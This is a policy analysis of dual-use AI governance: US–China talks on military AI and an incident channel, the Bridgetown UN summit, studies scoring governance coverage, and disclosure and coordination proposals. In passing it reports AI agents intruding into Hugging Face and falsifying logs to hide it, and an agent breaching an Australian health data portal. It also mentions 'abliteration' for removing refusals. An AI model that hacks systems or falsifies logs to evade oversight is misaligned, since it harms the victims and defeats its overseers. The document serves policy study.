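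In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This goes further than the 2024 nuclear understanding and covers military AI, which the civil agreements exclude. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account of the talks, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent said but doesn't mention military operations.

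The dialogue between officials was due to resume on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place.

### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, sets out the steps for creating the channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff.

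Governments would find it hard to warn each other in time. A reporting deadline like California's 15 days would be too slow for a cyberattack that can spread across the world in hours. A government also can't pass on a warning about an incident its own companies haven't noticed, and detection is uncertain. Nearly 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, and they tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

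The two sides would also have to believe each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an AI agent from one country shutting down a hospital in the other. A prompt call to say that the attack was an accident might prevent retaliation, but a state that had attacked deliberately could make the same call. The claim would be more credible if it came with logs that the victim's experts could check, but sharing those logs would mean disclosing sensitive details about the model to a rival.

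*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Both views could be right, because officials who have met several times are more likely to trust an emergency call, even if their meetings produced no rules.

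### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers planned no negotiated agreement and excluded military AI. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

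The global AI safety framework urged by UN Secretary-General António Guterres would include shared safeguards, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. It would not be a treaty. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres wants national systems that work together, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than a single governance model for every country.

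Much of the summit concerned countries that use AI but don't build it. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wants buyers to have the right to switch off a model in an emergency. That could work for models hosted by their developers, but not for open-weight models.

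Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help countries build expertise, but the closing declaration named no donors. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either government. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have nearly all of the year to persuade them.

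### Who is absent

| Arrangement | Main job | Hazards | United States | China | Others absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing network** | Comparable tests | Several, including cyber and fraud | Founding member | Not a founder | Most states |
| **UN panel and Dialogue** | Scientific assessment and debate | Non-military AI in general | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Few; open to all UN members |
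| **Paris Call** | Political commitment | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign | Google and Meta at the launch; most states |
| **US–China channel** | Incident warning | Runaway agents, non-state actors | In | In | Every other state |
| **Bridgetown call** | Political appeal | Non-military AI in general | No known commitment | No known commitment | No list of supporting states |

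Only the bilateral channel clearly has both of the leading powers on board. It is also the only one that leaves out everybody else.

### Two powers or many

Guterres himself warned at Bridgetown that two states and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. This is one of the better arguments for concentrating on two countries. If he is right, an agreement between them could do more than a declaration by a hundred others. In the illustrative calculation with two leading countries, careful rules in both removed most of the risk.

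But that calculation assumes rules that make a release less likely, and an incident line is used only after something has gone wrong. The planned exchange of testing methods is closer to such rules. It might also help with the race that RAND modelled, where each side stays cautious only if it believes the other will. An American official who had seen how Chinese laboratories test their models would have some basis for that belief.

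A declaration joined by many states can help the victims of AI incidents more than an agreement between two. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. The US–China arrangement would not require either government to tell Australia about a similar incident, because its channel is only for alerts between the two. The Paris Call at least allows for warnings between any of its participating governments and companies. Alerts would also be most useful to the countries with the fewest response teams, which are not part of the negotiations in Shenzhen.

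The bilateral channel also depends on a single, unstable relationship. Economic officials run it alongside talks on tariffs and investment, so either side could suspend it over a trade dispute. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on the chips that Chinese companies may use abroad. If that had happened just before the 2024 talks, the Chinese delegation would probably have spent most of the meeting on it.

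A real agreement between the two governments on testing and release would probably close more of the membership gap than any declaration that neither joins, but no such agreement exists. For now, the Paris Call may well cover more than the channel does, because it contains commitments from leading American developers about unreleased models, while the channel has no public threshold, staff or opening date. That could change if the "joint guardrails" turned out to include conditions for releasing models. The Paris Call doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models unless their developers join it.

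### The agreements in the hypothetical case

Suppose countries A and B and the developer have all signed the Paris Call, and A's testing institute belongs to the network. The best time to intervene is before the developer publishes the model's weights. A single evaluation could cover both chemistry and cyber, so the results wouldn't be split between two offices in A that might never compare them. If the evaluators found that the model could plan an attack, they could warn the developer. But the Call doesn't oblige the developer to wait for the result, or A to block the release.

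The Call helps less afterwards. The developer's promise to be able to shut a model down applies only to operations within its control, so it doesn't cover the copies in B and C. The Call mentions "abliteration", a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, which the group could have used. Developers acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they don't promise any particular measure.

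The channel between Washington and Beijing would matter only if the United States and China were among the three countries. If the company were Chinese and the group were in the United States, American police who uncovered the plot could have their government alert Beijing, since a non-state actor planning a cyberattack is one of the hazards Bessent named. Beijing could then order the company to take down its copy. If the group were in Kenya instead, the police there would have no such channel.

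The UN panel might describe this type of attack in an annual report, which would help officials prepare for the next one. The proposed fund could pay for an incident response team in C if donors contribute. None of these agreements would require B to remove the model from its servers, even after C explained what the group was doing with it.

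## Studies that measure what AI governance covers

Individual cases can show that the rules on dual-use AI have gaps, but not how common the gaps are. Since 2024, several research groups and one person working alone have tried to quantify coverage. They measured different things: how much official documents discuss a risk, whether provisions are backed by any enforcement, what experts think of a government's measures, and how many countries have joined international initiatives.

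### Counting American documents

The largest of these studies, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They include executive orders, agency guidance and laws, as well as proposals that Congress hadn't passed.

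The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored every document on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A document got 1 if it didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 for "good coverage", which meant describing specific measures and clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. Hung and colleagues used these scores to calculate two figures for each risk: breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk, and depth, the share of those documents that give it good coverage.

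| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

None of the 24 risks reached a depth of 50%, though the cyberattack and weapons category had the third-highest depth. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents collude, come into conflict or set off failures in one another, scored poorly on both measures. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved many agents, happened six months after the study's cut-off date.

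The categories make it hard to measure how well governance documents cover dual-use AI. Cyberattack shares a row with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a document that covers hacking thoroughly and ignores biology scores the same as one that covers both. The 48 documents could all be about cyberattack, or each could cover a different single hazard. This row also overlaps with the one for dangerous capabilities. The researchers who ran the expert survey that Hung and colleagues used note that AI help with making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so it would be wrong to add the two rows' figures, 112 and 123.

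An appendix to the paper swaps two definitions, printing the one for fraud beside the heading for cyberattack and weapons, and the one for weapons beside the heading for fraud. Somebody probably just transposed two table cells. But if the scoring also used the swapped definitions, the figures for weapons and cyberattack would be the ones now listed under fraud, which are 160 mentions and 62 documents with good coverage.

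### Attention and adequacy

Hung and colleagues warn that they measured attention, which does not establish whether governance is effective. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. The count therefore excludes criminal laws against making a nerve agent or breaking into a computer, although they would apply to anyone who used a model to do either.

It's also unclear how many documents it takes to address a risk. Each document counts once, whether it is a minor bill or a major executive order, but one well-enforced statute could deal with a hazard better than 48 proposals. For example, Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord both came after the cut-off date. Adding them would barely change the totals, even though they have probably affected frontier models more than most of the 684 documents did.

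National security is the most frequently mentioned sector, with 415 documents, 282 of which give it good coverage, but a document can mention a sector without regulating it. Many civil AI rules leave out military and intelligence work, and under the scoring rules a clause that exempted the army would presumably count as a mention of national security. The category also includes diplomacy and foreign affairs as well as the armed forces. AGORA does not include secret documents, so the true amount of attention is probably higher.

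The scoring is only moderately reliable. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted a way of classifying documents by machine. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing a model, a small test for an archive of more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, cautions that the model tends to record coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. If so, the true counts are lower than the published ones. The depth scores could be too low or too high, because false mentions lower them and false ratings of "good coverage" raise them.

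In a separate experiment, five language models compared ten policy documents, and the results depended substantially on the model used. Three human experts agreed closely with one another on two pairs of those documents, but the models' scores differed from theirs. The American figures can still show large differences. The gap between 332 documents and nine is too large for such errors to explain, but the gap between 112 and 123 may not be meaningful.

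### Comparing attention with danger

Hung and colleagues also asked whether attention goes to the sectors most at risk. To find out, they used a survey of 272 experts that Saeri, Graham and colleagues conducted in late 2025 and reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey had three rounds and followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

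The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. To calculate the mismatch for each sector and risk, Hung and colleagues converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Finance has the top rating of 5 for fraud, which becomes 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the mismatch is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

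A second version also accounts for depth. The mismatch is the vulnerability minus √(s × (0.1 + 0.9d)), where s is the sector's share and d is the proportion with good coverage among documents that mention both the risk and the sector. Because of the 0.1, brief mentions still count a little. If d were 0.5 in the fraud example (an invented figure), the coverage term would be √(0.2 × 0.55), or about 0.33, and the mismatch about 0.67. To get a single score for a sector, Hung and colleagues squared its 24 mismatches, averaged them and took the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest ones.

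Finance and health care had the largest mismatches between AI governance coverage and experts' ratings of vulnerability. National security's mismatch widened when the measure included depth of coverage, because experts rate it so vulnerable that even its heavy coverage falls short.

These scores can rank sectors but can't measure how large a gap is. Most sectors have fairly high ratings, and no one would expect every document to mention every sector, so the method makes nearly all the mismatches positive, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. A fraud law protects banks without naming them, so the low share for finance may partly reflect laws that apply to everyone. It may also partly reflect existing financial regulation that AGORA leaves out.

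The survey's estimates are hard to interpret because two experts who gave the same probability may have imagined very different disasters. It asked for the probability that each risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Storms have caused losses of $100 billion, but events that kill a million people are much rarer. The average answer for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% if organisations and governments add no further AI safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, the averages for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattack were all still above 10%. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

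Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. The panel included risk specialists from financial firms, so this rating may reflect how well they know their own sector's weaknesses.

### Scoring provisions and enforcement

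Hung and colleagues did not measure whether anybody enforces the documents. A scoring exercise that one person posted on a web forum in 2026 did include enforcement. The author took 21 prominent instruments, among them the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of several AI companies, and scored each on 29 risks:

- 0 if the instrument doesn't address the risk;
- 1 if it mentions the risk but requires nothing;
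- 2 if it contains specific provisions;
- 3 if audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body back those provisions.

The 609 scores averaged 0.64. The author also grouped the 29 risks into eight domains, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and domain. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3.

The low average is a poor measure of whether specialised rules can cover enough, because any instrument that concentrates on one hazard lowers it, however well the instrument covers that hazard. If eight fully enforced laws each dealt perfectly with a different one of eight domains and ignored the other seven, every domain would have a strong rule. Yet eight of the 64 scores would be 3 and the rest 0, so the average would be 0.375, well below the figure for the real instruments.

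The 2% is more informative because it amounts to three or four combinations out of 168, which means at least half of the eight domains have no instrument with the top score. Almost all the top scores belong to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

Company policies did better than the AI Act on technical safety. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the Act. On security and conflict, both scored 2.3 again, while OpenAI's scored 2.0 and the Act 0.5. The Act did better on enforcement, and the company policies contain little about wider social effects. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored 0.

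Part of the difference comes from scoring each instrument separately. The AI Act leaves much of the detail on weapons and cyberattack to the EU's code of practice, so a reader of the Act alone would miss it. Similarly, California's SB 53 attaches fines to a company's voluntary policy, so a score for either document alone would understate what they do together.

The scores deserve much less weight than scores from a study with several independent scorers. One person chose the instruments, wrote the scale and applied it, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The author published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so others can challenge them.

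The author writes that no company policy scored 3 on any of the 29 risks. But if a domain's score is the average of its risk scores, a policy with no score above 2 can't average 2.3. Either some company provisions did score 3, or the author calculated the domain scores differently. The finding that companies write more than legislators do about technical safety would still hold after a correction, though the exact margins might change.

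### Asking experts in Australia

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, asked experts whether their government's measures were good enough. It published the results in August 2025 as the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, after the government called for a gap analysis to guide its next steps on AI regulation. Sixty-four people assessed five threats, using a method based on the UK's National Risk Assessment, which considers likelihood and severity separately.

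Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to an Australian government consultation on cybersecurity, gives the figures.

| Threat | Rated government measures inadequate | Thought at least moderate harm likely within five years | Expected high impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fails at its task or fakes the result | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| An agent exceeds its user's authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
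| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

"Moderate" harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and "high impact" harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. The experts considered government measures least adequate for loss of control, which they also thought least likely to cause harm soon. With 64 respondents, the difference between 78% and 93% is about ten people, so the order of the five threats matters less than the experts' agreement across all of them.

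The significance of that agreement depends on who the experts were. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes them as experts in AI and public policy from top universities, law firms and AI laboratories. It names a few contributors, including a philosopher at the Australian National University and the head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact, but does not explain how Good Ancestors recruited the panel. This omission matters because Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act and helps to organise Australians for AI Safety. If it mostly invited people from its own network, or if most of those who replied were already worried about AI, a large majority for "inadequate" was likely from the start.

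The panel also overlaps with the American study's authors. Alexander Saeri, who led the survey of 272 experts and co-wrote Hung and colleagues' paper, contributed to the Australian exercise. Greg Sadler, the Australian exercise's lead author, was also one of the larger survey's many authors. This overlap is not improper in such a small field, but it means the three studies do not independently confirm one another.

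The organisers judge specialised rules more favourably than the percentages suggest. In their article about the results, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), they write that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. They think the medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But they complain that "no one is responsible" for the risks of general-purpose AI.

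That is a claim about a responsibility gap, but the survey didn't test it directly. Its main questions were about whether measures were adequate, how likely harm was and how severe it would be. An expert might give the same rating of inadequate because no agency is in charge, because the agency in charge has no money, or because the dangerous models come from companies that Australian law doesn't reach.

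Australia's situation has changed since the survey. Its AI Safety Institute now has the job of testing new models and supporting regulators as risks emerge, though its stated goals don't include giving orders to developers. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) report in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026 and that the government had dropped a plan for an advisory body of AI experts. Once it has staff, the institute might persuade some of the 64 respondents to change their ratings, at least for dangerous capabilities, which have to be found before anyone can act on them.

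### Counting countries

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN advisory body, examined which countries were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mainly in the global South, were party to none. UN News (2025) repeated these figures and added that the seven countries were all developed.

The number of countries outside AI governance initiatives depends heavily on what counts as an initiative. The advisory body left out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so including them would have left hardly any country outside. The same choice would arise in an update. Counting attendance at the UN's Global Dialogue as membership would greatly change the figures, but it would not make any country safer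 from a dangerous model.

A count of countries is also only a rough guide to dual-use risk, because it gives a state with no AI developers the same weight as China or the United States. Many of the 118 countries have binding duties under other agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN's figure is a better measure of exclusion from discussions about AI, which was the advisory body's main concern, than of how many countries are outside the rules on a particular hazard.

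A count more relevant to dual-use AI would list the rules that bind each company that trains the most capable models and each service that hosts them. By that measure, the Paris Call would cover OpenAI and Anthropic well but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers poorly, regardless of how many states signed it.

### The responsibility gap

The four exercises provide mixed evidence on scope. The American study found plenty of text on weapons, cyberattack and dangerous capabilities, so it provides little evidence that lawmakers have overlooked these risks. The evidence for a gap is stronger for interactions between AI agents. Neither the American study nor the forum scoring measured whether any rule covers a plot that combines two hazards, which is where specialised rules are most open to doubt.

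None of the four studies measures responsibility well. The closest is the survey of 272 experts, who assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a single group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this mismatch a "responsibility gap", meaning that the harm would fall on people other than those who could prevent it. The same gap exists in aviation and medicines, where regulators have clear duties, so it doesn't show whether a government's cyber agency, its health ministry or its AI institute would act on a model that could help with both a biological virus and a computer break-in.

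Documents seldom show which agency would act first. It would be more useful to describe the same discovery separately to each agency that might be concerned and ask what it would do in the first day. If every agency named another, the country would have a responsibility gap even if its laws scored well for both breadth and depth. If two agencies claimed the lead, the country would have a different and probably easier problem. The Australian team has made its scenarios and threat definitions available to regulators and security agencies, so Australia could try this without writing new ones.

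## Proposals to join up the handling of different hazards

A government can decide in advance who is told about a dangerous AI capability and who deals with it, so it doesn't have to run an exercise to find out which agency would act first. Two American plans would do this across several hazards, and a third proposal would bring together experts from the G20 countries.

### Coordinated disclosure

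The most detailed plan dates from June 2024, when a group of policy researchers, after interviewing 66 experts, published a design for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities". They adapted it from the disclosure custom for software flaws, except that people would report what an AI model can do, such as planning the synthesis of a nerve agent. The design is for the United States and works as follows:

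1. Someone finds the capability. This could be the developer, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office that Congress has assigned to the job. The report covers the test results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors and spies would want.
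3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is on a common scale. The US cyber agency CISA already has such a scale for software flaws, with decisions that include "track", "attend" and "act".
4. The coordinator passes the report to a working group for that hazard, led by an existing agency. The health department would lead on biology, CISA on cyberattack, the nuclear security agency on nuclear weapons and the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons.
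5. The group checks the finding and responds. It might ask DNA suppliers to improve their screening, use the model to find and repair software flaws, or ask the developer to restrict access. Threats that could kill hundreds of people go to the president and the National Security Council.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers both know about the capability and can get a model that has it. A report therefore needs to arrive before a developer publishes the model's weights.

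The researchers expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and proposed 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million. With 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, which seems manageable.

Getting people to report may be harder. Companies worry that the government will leak their secrets, and independent testers can face legal risks. For example, a tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might be breaking secrecy laws. The plan therefore includes legal protection for companies and whistleblowers who report.

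The plan is weakest on capabilities that involve two hazards. The coordinator's staff would label each test result by hazard, such as biological or cyber, so that it reaches the right agency. A model that was good at both chemistry and hacking would presumably go to two working groups. The government's AI testers and the White House science office would sit on every group, so some officials would see both sets of results. But the plan doesn't specify which group would lead. The coordinator leads only when a capability fits no existing agency, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Letting it lead on mixed cases too would need only a small change to the design.

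### What exists in 2026

| Step | The 2024 plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Tests by developers, outsiders and government | Exists, but government access before release is voluntary |
| **Reporting** | One office for all hazards | A clearinghouse for software flaws only |
| **Triage** | A common scale for capabilities | A classified benchmark for cyber capabilities |
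| **Response** | Six working groups with named leads | Agencies with general duties, but no known set of groups |
| **Sharing abroad** | Left for later research | Partial and mostly informal |

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but that duty ended with the order. The benchmark and the clearinghouse come from the order of June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the Treasury Department runs the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. The clearinghouse therefore deals with flaws that a model finds in other people's software, not with what the model itself can do, so a researcher who discovered that a model could design a toxin would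 have no reason to report it there.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about the Gold Eagle programme overblown, even for software flaws. The experts did think the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

The voluntary review may also miss gradual progress. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that it is meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Several of the experts interviewed in 2024 had warned against relying on sudden jumps. If each of five releases were 20% more capable than the one before, none might count as a step-change, but the fifth would be about 2.5 times as capable as the model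 before the first (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

Some of what the plan describes has happened without a coordinator. In one of its scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model is unusually good at breaking into critical infrastructure, and defenders use the model to repair weaknesses first. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The company first gave the model to about 50 organisations, then announced an expansion to roughly 200 on the day of the June order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. In the plan's other scenario, a biological design tool gets dangerous sequences past DNA screening. Wittmann and colleagues found such a weakness and repaired it with the suppliers. Both cases suggest that companies and specialists can manage without a central office when only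 one hazard is involved and the finder knows whom to contact.

Sharing reports across borders is less developed. The 2024 researchers did not settle how the United States should pass reports to its allies. Two years later, no international agreement sets a procedure for this, which may be why British and German officials seem to have learned different amounts about the weaknesses in cryptography.

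### A plan built on connected risks

In a May 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a wider reform, arguing that AI risk comes from interactions. The report uses "interactions" in several senses. Its summary refers to interactions between AI tools and the institutions that use them, while its conclusion adds that capabilities in one domain can worsen a weakness in another. Only interactions between domains would show that agencies for different hazards need to work together.

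The report analyses risk with a formula common in national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the people or systems that might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the harm that would follow. Because the formula multiplies the three, halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. A government that can't stop an attacker can still reduce the risk by repairing software or stockpiling medicines.

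The Federation of American Scientists cautions that the formula is a heuristic, partly because the three factors affect one another. Suppose attackers make ten attempts to break into two hospitals, and an attempt succeeds 90% of the time at one and 10% at the other. The average vulnerability is 50%, so the formula gives five successful attacks, which is correct if the attackers divide their attempts equally. But if an AI tool shows them which hospital is weaker and they make all ten attempts there, they can expect nine successes, even though the number of attempts and the hospitals' defences haven't changed. This interaction between threat and vulnerability falls entirely within cyber defence, so a cyber agency could deal with it alone.

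### Whether the hazards interact

Two hazards merely co-occur if the same model makes both worse but the total harm is the sum of the two. They interact if the combination does more harm than that, or if dealing with one changes the other. For example, suppose that a chemical attack alone would kill 20 people and a failure of the local hospital's computers alone would kill two. If both happened on the same day, 50 people might die because doctors couldn't treat the poisoned patients properly. A chemical agency and a cyber agency that made separate estimates would expect 22 deaths and miss the other 28. (These figures are invented.)

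Developers' own policies list chemical, biological and cyber capabilities for the same models, which is good evidence that these hazards occur together. The Federation of American Scientists offers thinner evidence that they interact. It describes most of its worst cases one domain at a time, and its biological case barely mentions hacking. It also accepts that AI is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm".

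Its best example of hazards interacting is military. If an army uses AI to choose conventional targets and strikes a sensor or command post that also serves nuclear forces, the other side may think its nuclear weapons are under attack. AI can also shorten the time available to correct the mistake. This is plausible, but strategists worried about it long before current AI models existed, and the example doesn't involve biology. Another example is NotPetya, self-spreading malware that caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion, much of it far from the original target. NotPetya shows one hazard spreading through many sectors rather than two hazards combining.

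The workshops don't settle the matter either. Five of the six roundtables each covered one area (nuclear command, biology, cyber, military AI and very advanced general systems), and only the sixth was about connections between domains. The organisers set up the project to bring separate groups of experts together, so they probably expected to find connections. They also weren't seeking consensus, so the more than 300 participants didn't collectively endorse the claim.

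Stronger evidence came two months after the report, with the intrusion into Hugging Face. The intrusion is a clear case of interaction between hazards, in this case cyberattack and loss of control. No comparable public case yet links cyberattack with biological or chemical weapons.

Joint testing is justified when hazards occur together, even if they do not interact. A developer makes one decision to release a model, and that decision affects every hazard, so whoever advises on it needs all the test results. Joint emergency response is harder to justify unless the hazards interact, because doctors treating an outbreak and engineers restoring a power grid mostly need different things.

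### The foundation and the five pillars

The Federation of American Scientists' proposals roughly follow this division. They start with a "foundation" of government capacity that serves every domain. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get more resources to test models. A reserve corps of experts with security clearances would be ready to help in a crisis. Agencies would also have trusted channels to AI developers and other governments, with separate tracks for classified and unclassified warnings and a shared vocabulary for incidents.

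Five "pillars" rest on this foundation:

- measuring what AI systems can do, with early warning of dangerous capabilities;
- controlling the technical ingredients, such as chips, model weights and access;
- setting rules for high-stakes uses, such as military decisions and biological design;
- giving defenders better tools than attackers, and giving them those tools first;
- preparing hospitals, utilities and governments for attacks and accidents that nobody prevented.

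Specialists would still do much of the work under these headings. The plan lists DNA screening, software repair and disease surveillance as separate tasks. It is therefore less centralising than the argument behind it, and it could provide much of its benefit even if the hazards never interacted.

It also leaves open where the central capacity would sit. It could be in an expanded CAISI, a federally funded research centre, the National Security Council, the Department of Homeland Security or some mixture of these. Until a government chooses, nobody is responsible for joining the results together, which was the original problem. The 2024 plan also listed several places to put its coordinator, but it was more specific about the office's daily work.

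Joint testing depends on evidence that the government can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a follow-up about the June order, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs based only on trust in institutions.

### Expert groups for the G20

Neither American plan gives other countries much of a role. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Woods (2026) proposes that the G20, a forum of major economies, set up expert groups to respond to cyberattacks and biological threats that involve AI. El Financiero, which printed the article in Spanish, identifies Ngaire Woods as dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

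Woods's model is the regular contact between finance officials in the G7, a smaller group of rich countries. These officials already knew one another and understood other governments' concerns, so they could react quickly in a financial crisis. The AI experts would also start meeting before an emergency, and G20 members would then organise meetings in their own regions. Woods wants the G20 to go ahead even if the United States or China refuses to take part.

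The experts would then write basic rules for sharing information and managing a crisis, perhaps with help from an existing international organisation. Companies and researchers, as well as governments, could report risks. Woods compares this to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which are meant to let countries report an outbreak without fear that others will punish them. She admits those regulations are flawed. She also wants national laws that require developers to pass independent safety audits before anyone can buy or use their models.

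The proposal would cost little and needs no treaty, so governments could start within months. It would connect countries, but it is less clear that it would connect work on different hazards, because Woods writes of expert "groups" in one place and a single "group" in another. If there were two separate groups, each country's cyber and biological contacts might never meet, while a single group could compare warnings. The experts would also have no right to test models. If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining members might learn of a dangerous capability only after an attack.

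### The case for sectoral regulators

Critics of central AI oversight argue that when an AI system injures a hospital patient or empties a bank account, the harm occurs somewhere that already has a regulator. That regulator has inspectors, legal powers and long experience of how things go wrong there. It can also judge AI against the alternatives. A medicines regulator knows how often doctors make mistakes without AI, and a chemical weapons inspector knows that buying the ingredients may be harder than finding the recipe. Even the organisers of the Australian survey accept this argument for most AI risks.

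A central AI body could make the governance of these hazards worse. A company that sells diagnostic software might have to satisfy both the medicines regulator and the AI body, whose instructions could conflict. The new body would also compete with existing agencies for scarce specialists. If something went wrong, each regulator could blame the other. And an office that collected reports on the most dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

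The most serious objection is that officials could misuse their power. Under the June order, officials help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a powerful model, but the order gives no criteria for that choice, as Mondaq points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such arrangements could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

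Dividing authority over AI among agencies is untidy, but it limits the damage that one vindictive or mistaken official can do. During a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its technology. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported that the NSA and other parts of the government still continued to work with Anthropic. If one office had controlled all the government's dealings with AI companies, a quarrel with that office could have ended all of Anthropic's work with the government, including the work on repairing software.

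### Duties that no sector owns

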